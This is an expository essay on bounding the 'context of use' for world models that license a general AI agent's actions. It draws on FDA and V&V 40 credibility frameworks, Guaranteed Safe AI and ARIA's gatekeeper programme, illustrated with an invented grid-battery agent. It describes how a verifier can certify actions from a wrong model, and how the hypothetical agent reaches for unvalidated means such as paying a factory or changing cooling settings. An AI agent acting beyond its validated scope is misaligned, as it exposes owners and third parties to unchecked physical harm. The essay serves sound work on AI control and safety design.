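# Bounding the context of use of a world model that decides what a general AI agent may do

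## What a context of use is and why a world model needs one

Engineers rely on computational models for many decisions about the physical world. A program calculates how a metal implant bends or how air moves over a wing, and the result replaces some of the tests the engineers would otherwise have to run. No model matches reality everywhere, so an engineer needs to know whether a particular model is good enough for the decision at hand. Standards for judging simulations therefore tie trust in a model to a written purpose, called the *context of use*.

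Some proposals for safe AI would give a model much more power than this. They would let an AI agent, a program that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, act only when a model of its surroundings predicts an acceptable result. If the agent is general, and may take up tasks that nobody listed in advance, it is hard to write down what the model is for, and therefore just as hard to say which evidence would justify trusting it.

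The vocabulary for this problem comes mostly from medical devices, although other fields have their own versions (NASA, for example, has a standard for models and simulations). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee on the subject in 2010 and published its verification and validation standard, V&V 40, in 2018 (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, *In silico trials*, 2021). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on that standard in its guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The guidance is final but, like FDA guidance in general, not legally binding.

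### The question and the context of use

The *question of interest* is the specific real-world question or decision that the model helps to address. The *context of use* is the model's stated role and scope in addressing that question. *Credibility* is trust, based on the available evidence, in the model's predictions for a given context of use. A claim that a model is credible is therefore incomplete without a context of use.

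Pras Pathmanathan, a senior scientist at the FDA, illustrated the terms in the agency's 2024 webinar on the guidance with the example of a manufacturer that simulates the stresses and strains in a metal implant under load. "Is the device safe?" is too broad to be the question of interest, so Pathmanathan instead asked whether the device resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loading that the manufacturer anticipates. Fatigue fracture is cracking after many cycles of load, and a radial load presses towards or away from the implant's central axis.

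The narrower wording matters because it determines which experiments are relevant. Pathmanathan also mentioned a model that estimates how much a metal implant heats up when the patient is in an MRI scanner, where the metal can absorb energy from the radiofrequency coil. That model uses different equations and needs a different bench test. An engineer would learn almost nothing about heating from strain measurements. Because both fracture and heating affect whether the device is safe, no single set of experiments could show that a model answers the broad question correctly.

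For the fracture question, Pathmanathan's context of use combined the model's predictions with physical fatigue tests to estimate safety factors (the margin between the load a part can bear and the load it will meet) under the same worst-case loading. A full statement of the context of use would add the type of model, its main inputs and outputs, where the inputs come from, and which outputs are used in the answer. He called it critical to state whether bench, animal or clinical data will also help answer the question.

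Engineers collect evidence only after that. *Verification* checks that the software solves the model's equations correctly and that the numerical error is small. It needs no observations of the world. *Validation* compares the model's predictions with real observations. Engineers must also judge *applicability*, which is how relevant the validation evidence is to the stated context of use. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how bone reshapes itself around a hip stem. The validation data may come from a synthetic bone under controlled load in a laboratory, while the context of use covers the full range of patients' anatomies and loads.

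In machine learning, "validation" often refers to the data that developers use to tune a model before the final test. The FDA avoids that usage.

The rule that trust in a method applies only to a particular use has spread beyond simulation. The FDA's March 2026 draft on laboratory methods that replace animal tests includes context of use among its considerations, according to the National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), and the agency cautions that a method's appearance in one past review does not mean it is generally approved. *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026), from the law firm Jones Day, reports that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency also include a clear context of use in their joint principles for AI in drug development.

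### How influence and consequence make up model risk

How much evidence a model needs depends on the consequences of a mistake. V&V 40 and the FDA's guidance split this into two ratings. *Model influence* is how much the decision rests on the model compared with other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how bad the outcome is if the decision is wrong. The FDA recommends that manufacturers weigh both the severity of the harm and its probability. *Model risk* combines the two ratings and is the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision and so to harm.

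Asked by a listener at the FDA's webinar whether this step rates the model's robustness or the damage if the model goes wrong, Pathmanathan said it rates the damage. An excellent model can therefore carry a higher model risk than a crude one if more depends on it.

The risk matrix is a grid with influence along one axis and consequence along the other. Risk is lowest when both are low and rises as either increases. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the FDA's draft guidance on AI models in the development and manufacture of drugs, applies the grid to two hypothetical cases. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. An AI model predicts which trial participants have a low risk of it, and those participants go home after their dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system inspects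 images of every vial to check the fill volume. At the webinar, someone asked whether a device in the highest risk class could win approval on simulation alone, and Finn Donaldson, a panellist who leads a team in the FDA's device review office, responded with a more extreme case.

| Case | Evidence besides the model | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A: who may go home after a dose | None | High | High | High |
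| Drug B: is the vial filled correctly | Staff measure a sample from each batch | Low | High | Medium |
| Highest-class device, simulation only | None | At the maximum | At or near the maximum | High |

Donaldson thought the device case was possible in theory but "a hard road to travel". The comparison between the two drugs is more useful to a system designer, because the consequence of the decision is high for both and only the model's influence differs. Decision consequence depends on the question of interest, and the FDA tells sponsors (the companies that submit a drug) to rate it without regard to how they use the model. A designer who keeps the same question can still lower the risk by adding evidence that does not come from the model, such as the batch samples for Drug B.

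The rating then determines how strong the evidence must be. For a bench test, an engineer might validate against one sample, several samples, or enough samples for statistical analysis, and a medium model risk could justify using several. Brent Craven, another FDA scientist on the panel, pointed out that even V&V 40 doesn't prescribe a way to score the resulting credibility, so somebody has to write a justification and somebody else has to accept it.

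### What changes when the model is learned

The 2023 guidance applies to models that start from first principles, such as the laws of mechanics. It excludes standalone statistical models and pure machine learning. Where a model mixes the two, Pathmanathan advised separating the parts as far as possible, applying the guidance to the physics and looking elsewhere for guidance on the rest. The exclusion matters here because the models that AI researchers want to use to control agents are largely learned from data.

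The FDA's 2025 draft goes some way towards filling the gap. It carries over the high-level ideas of V&V 40 (question, context of use, model risk) to AI models, in seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use, including what the model will represent, how people will use its outputs and what other information will go into the answer.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Develop a plan to establish the model's credibility within that context. The plan describes the model, its training and development data, and its evaluation on test data that are independent of the development data.
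5. Execute the plan.
6. Document the results, with any deviations from the plan.
7. Determine whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The FDA lists five possible outcomes for a model that fails at the seventh step. The sponsor may add other kinds of evidence to reduce the model's influence; test more rigorously or add development data; introduce controls to mitigate the risk; change the modelling approach; or accept that the model is inadequate and reject or revise the context of use. The first and third outcomes leave the model unchanged and alter only the evidence or controls used alongside it.

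The FDA does not appear to have finalized the draft as of early October 2026. Its page for the document carries the labels "Draft" and "Not for implementation", and a timeline in Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* listed it as pending in July 2026. Turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI plans uncertain, as Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* When it issued the draft, however, the FDA described the approach as consistent with how its staff already reviewed applications, and counted more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016.

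Both documents are about medical products. Nobody has to apply either of them to an AI agent that trades electricity or runs a warehouse, and anyone who does is arguing by analogy. The analogy is good up to a point, and understanding how the agent's model works helps show where it stops holding.

### From a prediction to a licensed action

A *world model* is a model that predicts how an environment changes in response to an agent's actions. Usage varies a good deal. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, counts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making, and this takes in models that only predict how a scene will continue. To judge an action, a model has to take the action as an input. In Zhu's notation the environment itself follows a rule of the form

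p(next state | current state, action, environment)

which gives the probability of each next state, and the world model is a learned approximation to that rule. The agent usually cannot see the full state. It has a history of observations and past actions, and from these it must infer both the state and the kind of environment it is in. A prediction can thus go wrong because the model has the dynamics wrong, or because it has the dynamics right and starts from a mistaken picture of the present.

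Zhu writes that a *model* needs to reproduce only selected properties of reality that matter for its intended purpose. V&V 40 is based on much the same idea. In his account, the word *world* expresses an ambition to learn knowledge that is useful across many environments and tasks, whereas an ordinary engineering model covers one narrowly specified system. This breadth makes a world model attractive for a general agent, but it also makes the model's context of use hard to write.

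Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, put such a model at the centre of a safety architecture, which they favour over reliance on testing alone. It has three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
- The *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model.

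The guarantee can be a formal proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of violating the specification, or, where neither is available, an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues also say that the world model should represent all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them conservatively. Over-approximating means including more outcomes than can really occur, so that the model errs on the side of caution.

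Their definition concerns the AI system as a whole, but a designer can apply the same three parts to one action at a time. A *licensed action* is an action that the system permits because the world model predicts an acceptable outcome. One simple form of the rule is: permit action *a* only if

P(violation within time *H* | history, *a*) ≤ ε

where the world model supplies the probability, the specification defines a violation, and people choose the time horizon *H* and the tolerance ε.

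In an invented example, an agent runs a large battery on an electricity grid and decides every five minutes whether the battery should charge, discharge or rest. Under the specification, no cell may exceed 45 °C, and the voltage where the battery joins the grid must stay within 5 per cent of its normal value. The horizon is one hour and the tolerance is 1 in 100,000.

At six in the evening, the agent proposes to discharge the battery at full power for half an hour. The system passes the proposal to the world model, together with recent readings of temperature, charge and voltage. The world model predicts a range of possible courses for the next hour. The verifier works out an upper bound on the probability that any limit is broken, say 1 in 400,000, and compares it with the tolerance. The bound is within the tolerance, so the system sends the command to the battery. If the bound had been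 too high, the system would have blocked the command and switched to its *fallback*, the restricted behaviour it adopts when it cannot rely on the model. Here, the fallback might be to let the battery rest.

In V&V 40's terms, the question of interest at that moment is whether half an hour of discharge at full power will keep the cells and the voltage within their limits. This question is about as narrow as the one about the implant, but the model influence is higher. Bench tests accompany the implant model and batch samples accompany the vial inspection, while the world model has no comparable evidence alongside it when the command goes out. Drug A is in the same position, since the model's output alone determines who goes home. Donaldson made this point about medical software at the FDA's webinar, saying that when "the model is the device", influence is generally much higher and the FDA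 may expect more credibility.

The verifier is not a second source of evidence about the battery, because it computes its bound from the world model's own predictions. If the model underestimates how quickly the cells heat up, the verifier can produce a valid proof whose conclusion is wrong for the real battery. Verification in V&V 40 checks that software solves its equations correctly, and a verifier in the sense of Dalrymple and colleagues checks a system's behaviour against a specification. Neither compares the model with reality, which is the job of validation. The specification provides no evidence about the world either, since it records what people are willing to accept.

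The model's influence is still not quite total. An operator may be watching with the power to veto a command, and a second, independent prediction would count as other evidence. A thermal switch that disconnects the battery at 50 °C, whatever the model predicts, would limit the damage from a bad decision, but the decision would still rest on the model. The switch therefore counts among the FDA's controls to mitigate risk. Without such additions, the invented battery example falls in the highest-risk corner of the matrix, because the model has high influence and a wrong decision could start a battery fire.

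This position is harder than a medical sponsor's because of the number of decisions. A sponsor typically presents one body of evidence for one regulatory decision, while the invented agent makes 288 decisions a day, or 105,120 a year. If each decision carried the maximum tolerated breach probability of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of breaches would be about one a year, even if the world model were exactly right.

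### Questions that nobody fixed in advance

Under both V&V 40 and the FDA's draft, people state the question before anyone relies on the model, and everything afterwards depends on it. The question determines the decision consequence, while the context of use determines the model's influence and which test data are relevant. The FDA also encourages sponsors to discuss the plan with it before they carry it out. An *open-ended agent*, one whose tasks and means nobody has listed in advance, disrupts this order because it raises new questions as it works.

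Suppose the owner of the invented battery tells the agent to cut the site's electricity bill. The obvious way is to charge the battery when power is cheap and discharge it when power is expensive, and the limits on temperature and voltage cover the main dangers of doing so. The agent then finds that it could save more by paying a nearby factory to move its heavy machinery to the night shift, or by changing the settings of the battery's cooling system. These options raise two new questions of interest, namely whether the factory's transformer can take the added night load and whether the cooling system works reliably at settings nobody has tried. No one has written a context of use for either question or collected any evidence on it. The world model may still return a prediction, since a learned model will generally compute an output for any input of the right form. The verifier can then turn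 that prediction into a bound that looks just like the bound for an ordinary discharge.

The coverage condition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* rules this out in principle, because a world model that represented every relevant effect would already include the transformer. But someone has to establish that the model does represent every relevant effect, and for an open-ended agent there is no list of effects to check against. Dalrymple and colleagues warn in the same paper that powerful AI is itself likely to create novel situations, so designers should assume that conditions will shift. They raise this against safety arguments that depend on testing, but it also applies to the world model to the extent that the model's credibility comes from comparisons with past events.

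The FDA faces a similar problem with generative AI. In August 2026 its device centre published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which the law firm Mintz summarised in *FDA In Flux* (2026). The discussion paper lists uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use among the risks. It rates risk by how independently the device acts and what happens if someone relies on a wrong output, two measures that resemble influence and consequence. The agency says that exhaustive testing of bounded inputs and outputs may not be practical for these devices. It is considering competence tests instead, modelled on how human clinicians earn their credentials, and is asking whether closer monitoring after release could make up for greater uncertainty before it. These proposals are open for comment until 19 October 2026 and do not settle how to bound a device's intended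 use.

If its question changes, a drug company can return to the first of the seven steps, rewrite the context of use and spend months gathering new evidence, but the agent in the invented example has five minutes until its next decision. It will use the old model to answer the new question unless someone has set it up to recognise the change and stop.

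## Deciding how wide a context to attempt

A designer can avoid many of these stops by writing a wider context of use at the start. If the context for the invented battery already covered deals with neighbouring factories, the agent could arrange the night shift without waiting for anyone. But the designer would first need evidence about transformers, production schedules and how reliably factory managers keep agreements, before knowing whether the agent would propose such a deal.

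The widest option is for the designer to write a single context for everything the agent might do. The narrowest is for someone to certify small pieces of a world model one at a time and for the agent to plan only through the certified pieces. The more familiar choice, one context for each application, falls between the two.

### One context for everything

The case for a single context starts from the agent's abilities. An agent that can handle many different tasks presumably has a lot of information about how its surroundings work. It may already contain a world model as broad as those abilities, which the designer would only have to extract. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *General agents contain world models*.

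The environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and *P* is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, on every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best any agent could achieve. The failure rate therefore measures the shortfall against the best possible agent, not the share of attempts that fail.

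Given such an agent, anyone who can query its choices can compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose a maintenance robot can succeed either by repairing a machine or by fetching an engineer. If the robot is competent and goes for the engineer, the repair was probably less likely to succeed. A carefully chosen series of such choices narrows the estimate of the underlying probabilities. The estimate improves as the agent gets closer to perfect or handles longer goals. But Richens and colleagues also show that nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from the choices of an agent that is perfect only at immediate goals.

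They think extracting a world model from the agent could help with safety. Several proposals, including the one by Dalrymple and colleagues, require an accurate model to check an agent's plans, but agents may become capable faster than people learn to model their environments. A model extracted from the agent would at least improve as the agent does.

The theorem guarantees that the extracted model is accurate if the agent is competent. To trust the model everywhere, someone must therefore already know that the agent is competent everywhere, or at least on the probe goals for every transition that matters. The proof needs only a small set of *n* goals, not every goal up to depth *n*, but nobody knows this much about an open-ended agent. In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely on some goals,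 so the strict assumption may be stronger than necessary. However, they measured average errors, and a safety check depends on the model's accuracy for the particular transition being checked.

An extracted model also isn't independent of the agent. If the invented agent is wrong about the factory's transformer, the extracted model will contain the same mistake, and the plan will pass a check against that model.

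The theorem's assumptions also fit the battery badly. The agent must be able to see the full state of the environment, but sensors miss most of what happens inside a battery cell. The probabilities must not change over time, yet they do as cells age. Finally, every state must be reachable from every other, and no sequence of actions turns a burnt battery back into a working one. This last assumption therefore fails for the kind of irreversible harm that a safety check should prevent.

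Long goals cause a separate problem. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that when goals may be arbitrarily long, an imperfect agent cannot keep its failure rate under any fixed bound below 1 across all of them (Proposition 3.1). The proof strings together copies of a single goal. If the agent's chance of achieving a goal once is just under 99 per cent of a perfect agent's, and it must achieve that goal repeatedly, returning to the start each time, the shortfall compounds. After 69 repetitions, its chance of having succeeded every time is less than half of a perfect agent's.

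Lu and colleagues title their proposition "General agents are not universal", but they prove something narrower. The proposition applies to agents whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal, and the proof assumes that such an agent handles each repetition of a goal just as it would handle the goal alone. The proof also requires tasks of unlimited length, so the proposition doesn't apply if a designer caps the length of a task, as Richens and colleagues do with *n*. A context of use should therefore limit how long a chain of actions the agent may plan, as well as which kinds of action it may take.

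A wide context might instead be based on physics, without relying on the agent's competence. Dalrymple and colleagues grade approaches to world modelling from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would give if they worked. At level 4, modellers prove that the world model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws. At level 5, they need no world model, because the safety specification covers all possible worlds. Dalrymple and colleagues call the physics-based approach very ambitious, mainly because it needs an immense amount of computation. Even with this approach the context is bounded, because the specification must also require the system to stay where current physical theories are accurate.

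A universal context also needs a universal specification. A rule that the agent must not harm the people who would work the factory's night shift is much harder to write down than "No cell above 45 °C". Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person and the world, so the rule requires a very detailed world model. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. Widening the context therefore makes the specification harder to write and the model harder to validate.

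### A patchwork of certified pieces

Lu and colleagues expect an agent's implicit model to be good in some parts of the environment and poor in others, so they give up on a wide context and want a tester to find out which parts are which. Many long tasks depend on a few bottleneck steps, such as logging in to a website or submitting a checkout form. Errors in other parts of the environment may do no damage, because no successful plan involves those parts.

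Their unit of certification is a single transition, in which action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The test, which they adapted from the one by Richens and colleagues, has four steps:

1. The tester picks the transition and some alternative first action, *b*.
2. The tester offers the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. Both involve trying action *a* in state *s* a total of *n* times. If the agent opens with *a*, exactly *r* of the tries must lead to *s′*. If it opens with *b*, exactly *r* + 1 of them must.
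3. The tester repeats the offer for every *r* from 0 to *n* − 1. A competent agent picks whichever count is more likely, so it opens with *b* while *r* is low and switches to *a* at some value *k*. The tester's estimate of the probability is (*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1).
4. The agent's choices and the permitted failure rate imply a range for the probability. The tester certifies the transition if the true probability lies within that range.

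With *n* = 20 and a true probability of 0.5, ten successes are more likely than either nine or eleven, so a perfect agent switches at *r* = 10. The estimate is 10.5/21, which is exactly 0.5. With a permitted failure rate of 0.05, the range is about 0.46 to 0.54.

The example also shows that the failure rate has little to do with safety in the ordinary sense. Even a perfect agent gets exactly ten successes in 20 tries only about 18 per cent of the time, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.05 will miss this goal more than four times in five.

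Under Theorem 3.2, the error for a certified transition has the following limit, provided that δ is below 0.5:

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

The first term arises because 20 tries can only divide the range from 0 to 1 into 21 steps. The second arises because the agent is imperfect, which makes its switching point less exact. With *n* = 20, δ = 0.05 and *P* = 0.5, the terms are 0.026 and 0.014, so the error is at most about 0.04.

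Comparing this with the 2025 bound requires care because *n* is used in two ways. Lu and colleagues call it the goal depth when they state the theorem, but in the proof it is the number of tries, and the goals have depth 2*n* + 1. The table compares both bounds on the same goals, for *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.05.

| Tries | Goal depth | 2026 bound (Theorem 3.2) | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
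| 100 | 201 | 0.019 | 0.051 |
| 2,000 | 4,001 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

The 2026 bound is much tighter for short goals, but it never falls below 0.014 because the agent is imperfect. The 2025 bound keeps shrinking and becomes the tighter one at roughly 1,300 tries. Lu and colleagues claim an advantage for the 2026 bound only for small failure rates and moderate *n*.

The experimenters tested the method in a simulated maze of 625 cells. In one task, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. In another, they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent was supposed to write on the paper, but it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. In this maze, certification picked out the places where the agent could plan, although the experimenters knew the maze completely.

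The method depends on such knowledge because its fourth step compares the agent's answers with the true transition probability, which Algorithm 1 takes as an input. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a tester could get a good enough estimate from a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements. They call the result a scoped audit of the agent and leave certification without the true probability to future work.

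This makes the certificate much less useful when a separate world model licenses each action, because anyone who knows the true probability can put it straight into that model. By asking the agent twenty either-or questions, the designer would learn more about the agent, but the designer needs to know whether the licensing model is right about the battery, which ordinary validation tests directly.

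Rare events are even harder to test. With 20 tries in each goal, a perfect agent gives the same 20 answers for every true probability below 1/21 (about 0.048). The tester therefore can't distinguish an event that happens once in 100 attempts from one that happens once in 100,000, which is the tolerance in the battery example. Lowering the lowest switching point to that tolerance would take about 100,000 tries in each goal. Lu and colleagues tested accuracy on transitions with true probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so their results can't be relied on for events as rare as a battery fire should be. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent that is imperfect or has a limited horizon may not have to learn some low-probability transitions at all.

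What about the transitions that nobody has certified? Theorem 3.3 concerns an agent that does badly on a set of goals, falling short of a perfect agent by more than some fraction γ on every one, where γ is larger than δ. Someone can then construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent, with a failure rate of at most δ. On at least one transition, the false model differs from the truth by more than

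(γ − δ)M / ((2 − δ)n)

where *M* is a perfect agent's chance of success. If γ is 0.5, δ is 0.05, *M* is 0.9 and *n* is 20, the difference is more than 0.01. Somebody who watches only the agent's behaviour can't rule the false model out.

Lu and colleagues make no claim about uncertified transitions, because an agent may do badly there through poor planning even if its model is accurate. A gap in the patchwork means that nobody knows whether the model is right there. A designer deciding whether to license an action has to treat such gaps as outside the context.

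The pieces also have to work together. Lu and colleagues suggest using certified transitions as reliable sub-goals in longer plans. This makes sense if, as they assume, the state contains everything that affects what happens next. But in a real battery, two moments with identical sensor readings can differ in how worn the cells are, or in how much heat remains deep inside them after the last discharge. A discharge that was safe when tested alone may not be safe straight after another one. The smaller the pieces, the more connections between them somebody has to review.

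### One context for each application

Dalrymple and colleagues lean towards this middle width. They write that the world model need not be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the safety specification and the system's context of use. Designers can often define safety for a single-task service in terms of that task, but a general-purpose assistant may need much broader definitions of harm.

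An application's context of use can still be narrow or wide. The worked examples include a system that screens nucleic acid sequences before anyone synthesises them, an agent that stabilises the climate, and a household robot that does "diverse" tasks in homes with different layouts and keeps learning as it goes. The robot looks much like an open-ended agent, except that it is limited to homes.

David Dalrymple, one of the paper's two lead authors, also wrote *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the original thesis for a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. He proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps an agent within agreed limits "for a given application". He wanted to show that the *workflow* for building gatekeepers could be universal, although each gatekeeper would have its own application. He aimed for a proof of concept in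 at least one narrow domain, and electricity grids were one candidate.

Dalrymple also listed what makes an application suitable for an early demonstration. Several of his criteria are useful to anyone choosing a context:

- Scientists should broadly agree on how the system works, and people should be able to measure it in enough detail.
- The system should be predictable in principle, so that tiny differences at the start do not swamp the forecast.
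- Some existing method should already handle the problem, so that there is something to compare a new model with.

Charging and discharging the invented battery probably meets all of these. The deal with the factory meets them less well. Electrical engineers know how transformers heat up, but there is no comparable science for predicting whether this particular manager will keep the machines off until ten at night.

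ARIA backed the programme with £59 million and funded nine teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One project, SAGEflex, resembles the invented example. It aims to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and home and community batteries across Britain's grid, using many learning agents that make local decisions. The Oxford researchers say that a lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting such systems, and they plan to write safety specifications and a graded set of test problems.

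Suppose such a project produced a well-validated model of how thousands of batteries together affect the grid's voltage. That model and the one the invented agent needs would both be about batteries on a grid, yet the first might not help predict whether one battery's cells will pass 45 °C in the next hour. A model is validated for an intended use, and neither the name of the application nor the type of model is enough to specify that use. A designer who borrows a model because it has passed tests "for grid applications" is relying on a description as vague as the question "Is the device safe?"

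The programme has changed a good deal since 2024. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part. Frontier models had improved faster than he had expected, and a dedicated team seemed less valuable because many of the capabilities would probably arrive anyway. ARIA had launched that part to support a "general-purpose" workflow, according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page. Dalrymple had planned for it to demonstrate, in simulation, a learned controller with verifiable safety bounds that outperformed uncertified controllers.

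Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million has moved from machine learning to mathematical tools, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The first focus for applications is now cybersecurity. The thesis still lists grid balancing, but as a use the tools might make possible if the programme succeeds. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

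The stated reasons for the change don't include a finding that application-sized contexts don't work. But the change may delay evidence about physical systems such as batteries beyond what the original plan suggested. Success in cybersecurity would only partly transfer to these systems, because a program's source code already describes much of what the program does precisely, whereas someone has to build a description of a battery from measurements. Even formally verified software runs on physical hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention attackers who broke into verified systems through the hardware's physical properties.

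A sceptic could object that, however narrow the context, the world is too complex to model accurately, so a proof about the model is weak evidence about reality. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection and offer several replies.

One reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The formula is cautious because it counts every error as a violation. For the invented battery, an hour is 12 steps, so ε must be below about 1 in 1.2 million to keep model error within the tolerance of 1 in 100,000. At 105,120 steps a year, an error rate at that limit means about one error every eleven years, so watching a single battery could not establish such a rate in any useful time. The reply is correct, but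 someone still has to supply ε, and each new kind of action needs its own.

They also argue that an AI system powerful enough to be seriously dangerous would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives this some formal support. The argument works best for an AI system that takes control on purpose. It works less well for accidents, because an agent can start a battery fire through ignorance, without an accurate world model.

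Finally, they point out that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is a good reason to have a world model and write down its assumptions, but it doesn't support choosing a wide context over a narrow one, because a wide context needs more assumptions to hold at once.

### Setting the width for the battery

A designer can sensibly start with the application, but still has to decide where it ends. A workable test for whether two actions belong together is whether they share a specification, a model and most of their validation evidence. Charging, discharging and resting the hypothetical battery easily pass this test, because the same temperature and voltage limits apply to all three, the same cells heat up and cool down, and measurements of one are relevant to the others.

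Within that context, the designer can use the patchwork's record-keeping without its method of questioning the agent. For each combination of temperature, charge and power, the record would show whether anyone has compared the model's predictions with the real battery. Combinations without an entry count as outside the context.

The agent's idea of changing the cooling settings is harder to judge. The cells and the temperature limit are the same, but nobody has measured how the battery behaves at the new settings, so the idea stays outside the context of use until somebody does. The factory deal fails the test altogether because it needs a specification that protects other people, a model of somebody else's equipment and a way to predict whether a manager will keep a promise.

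With a narrow context, the owner may miss out on savings that the agent has found. But the context limits only what the agent may do based on the world model. The agent can still suggest the factory deal to the owner, who can ask an electrician to inspect the transformer and then sign an ordinary contract. The decision then rests largely on the electrician's evidence, and the model's influence is much lower than it would be for a licensed action.

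## Writing the question and the limits into the statement

The designer of the invented battery system has chosen a narrow context that covers charging, discharging and resting. The designer must now write that context down precisely enough for a program to check whether a proposed plan falls inside it.

"Is this agent safe?" is no more useful here than "Is the device safe?" was for the implant. It leaves out what the agent may do, what state the battery starts in, what the weather is like, how far ahead anyone looks, what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. A question that evidence can answer has to supply all six:

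> Is the probability of harm *Q* over horizon *H* at most ε for every plan in set *A*, started from a state in set *S* under conditions *E*?

In symbols, the answer is yes if

P(*Q* within *H* | *a*, *s*, *e*) ≤ ε for every *a* in *A*, *s* in *S* and *e* in *E*

P here is the real probability, which the world model only estimates. The rule for licensing an action had a similar form but used the world model's estimate.

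The template also helps when an open-ended agent keeps raising new questions. People fix the sets of allowed plans, states and conditions in advance, then the agent picks a plan and the sensors report the state. As long as the plan, state and conditions all lie in their sets, the question is one that people have already asked.

### The battery in full

The battery in this invented example can charge or discharge at up to 40 megawatts (MW). Its world model predicts the temperature of the cells and the voltage on the feeder, the line that joins the battery to the rest of the grid, for the next four hours. The model is meant for outdoor temperatures between −5 and 35 °C. As before, no cell may exceed 45 °C and the voltage must stay within 5 per cent of normal.

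The agent now proposes a *dispatch*, a schedule of 48 five-minute steps that fills the four hours, instead of asking about one five-minute command at a time. The system licenses or refuses the schedule as a whole. The owner accepts harm in at most 1 in 10,000 dispatches. The agent also has tools for placing orders on the electricity market and sending email, neither of which acts on the battery directly.

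### What goes wrong when a part is missing

Without *A*, the question covers everything the agent can do, including sending emails. The set *A* should describe means rather than aims. A set defined by an aim, such as "plans that cut the electricity bill", would include paying the factory to run at night. A program can check whether a plan fits a description of means, such as "schedules of 48 steps, each between full charge and full discharge, sent to the battery's controller". The fixed length also stops the agent from joining steps into ever longer plans.

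*A* must also be limited to schedules that the model would approve. Some schedules of the right form will overheat the cells, and the model is used to screen those out. The question is therefore whether the approved schedules are as safe as the model predicts.

The statement includes *S* because the same dispatch can be harmless from one starting point and dangerous from another. If two hours at full power heat the cells by 14 °C, cells that start at 24 °C end at 38 °C, and cells that start at 34 °C end at 48 °C. The world model takes the starting temperature into account, but engineers may never have checked its predictions for cells that start warm, or with one cooling unit out of order. Without *S*, the system would rely on those predictions as much as any others. The designer should define *S* by sensor readings, because the system has only those when it decides. If a sensor can read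 2 °C too low, a ceiling of 35 °C on the reading admits cells at 37 °C, and the evidence has to cover those too.

*E* describes the surroundings for the whole horizon. If it is 33 °C outside at noon and will reach 37 °C by three o'clock, checking only the noon temperature would let the dispatch through. Since the system has to decide before it knows the afternoon's weather, the designer may want the forecast to stay a couple of degrees inside the limits.

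The words "for every" matter as much as the list of conditions. Suppose that 1 per cent of dispatches run when it is hotter than 33 °C and that the model is too optimistic about them. If 1 in 200 of these causes harm and all other dispatches are harmless, the average risk is 1 in 20,000. This is within the tolerance, although each dispatch in the heat carries 50 times the tolerated risk. Air conditioning may also push up the price of electricity on hot days, which would give the agent a reason to dispatch the battery more often then. If dispatches in the heat rise to 5 per cent of the total, the average risk becomes 1 in 4,000, which exceeds the tolerance.

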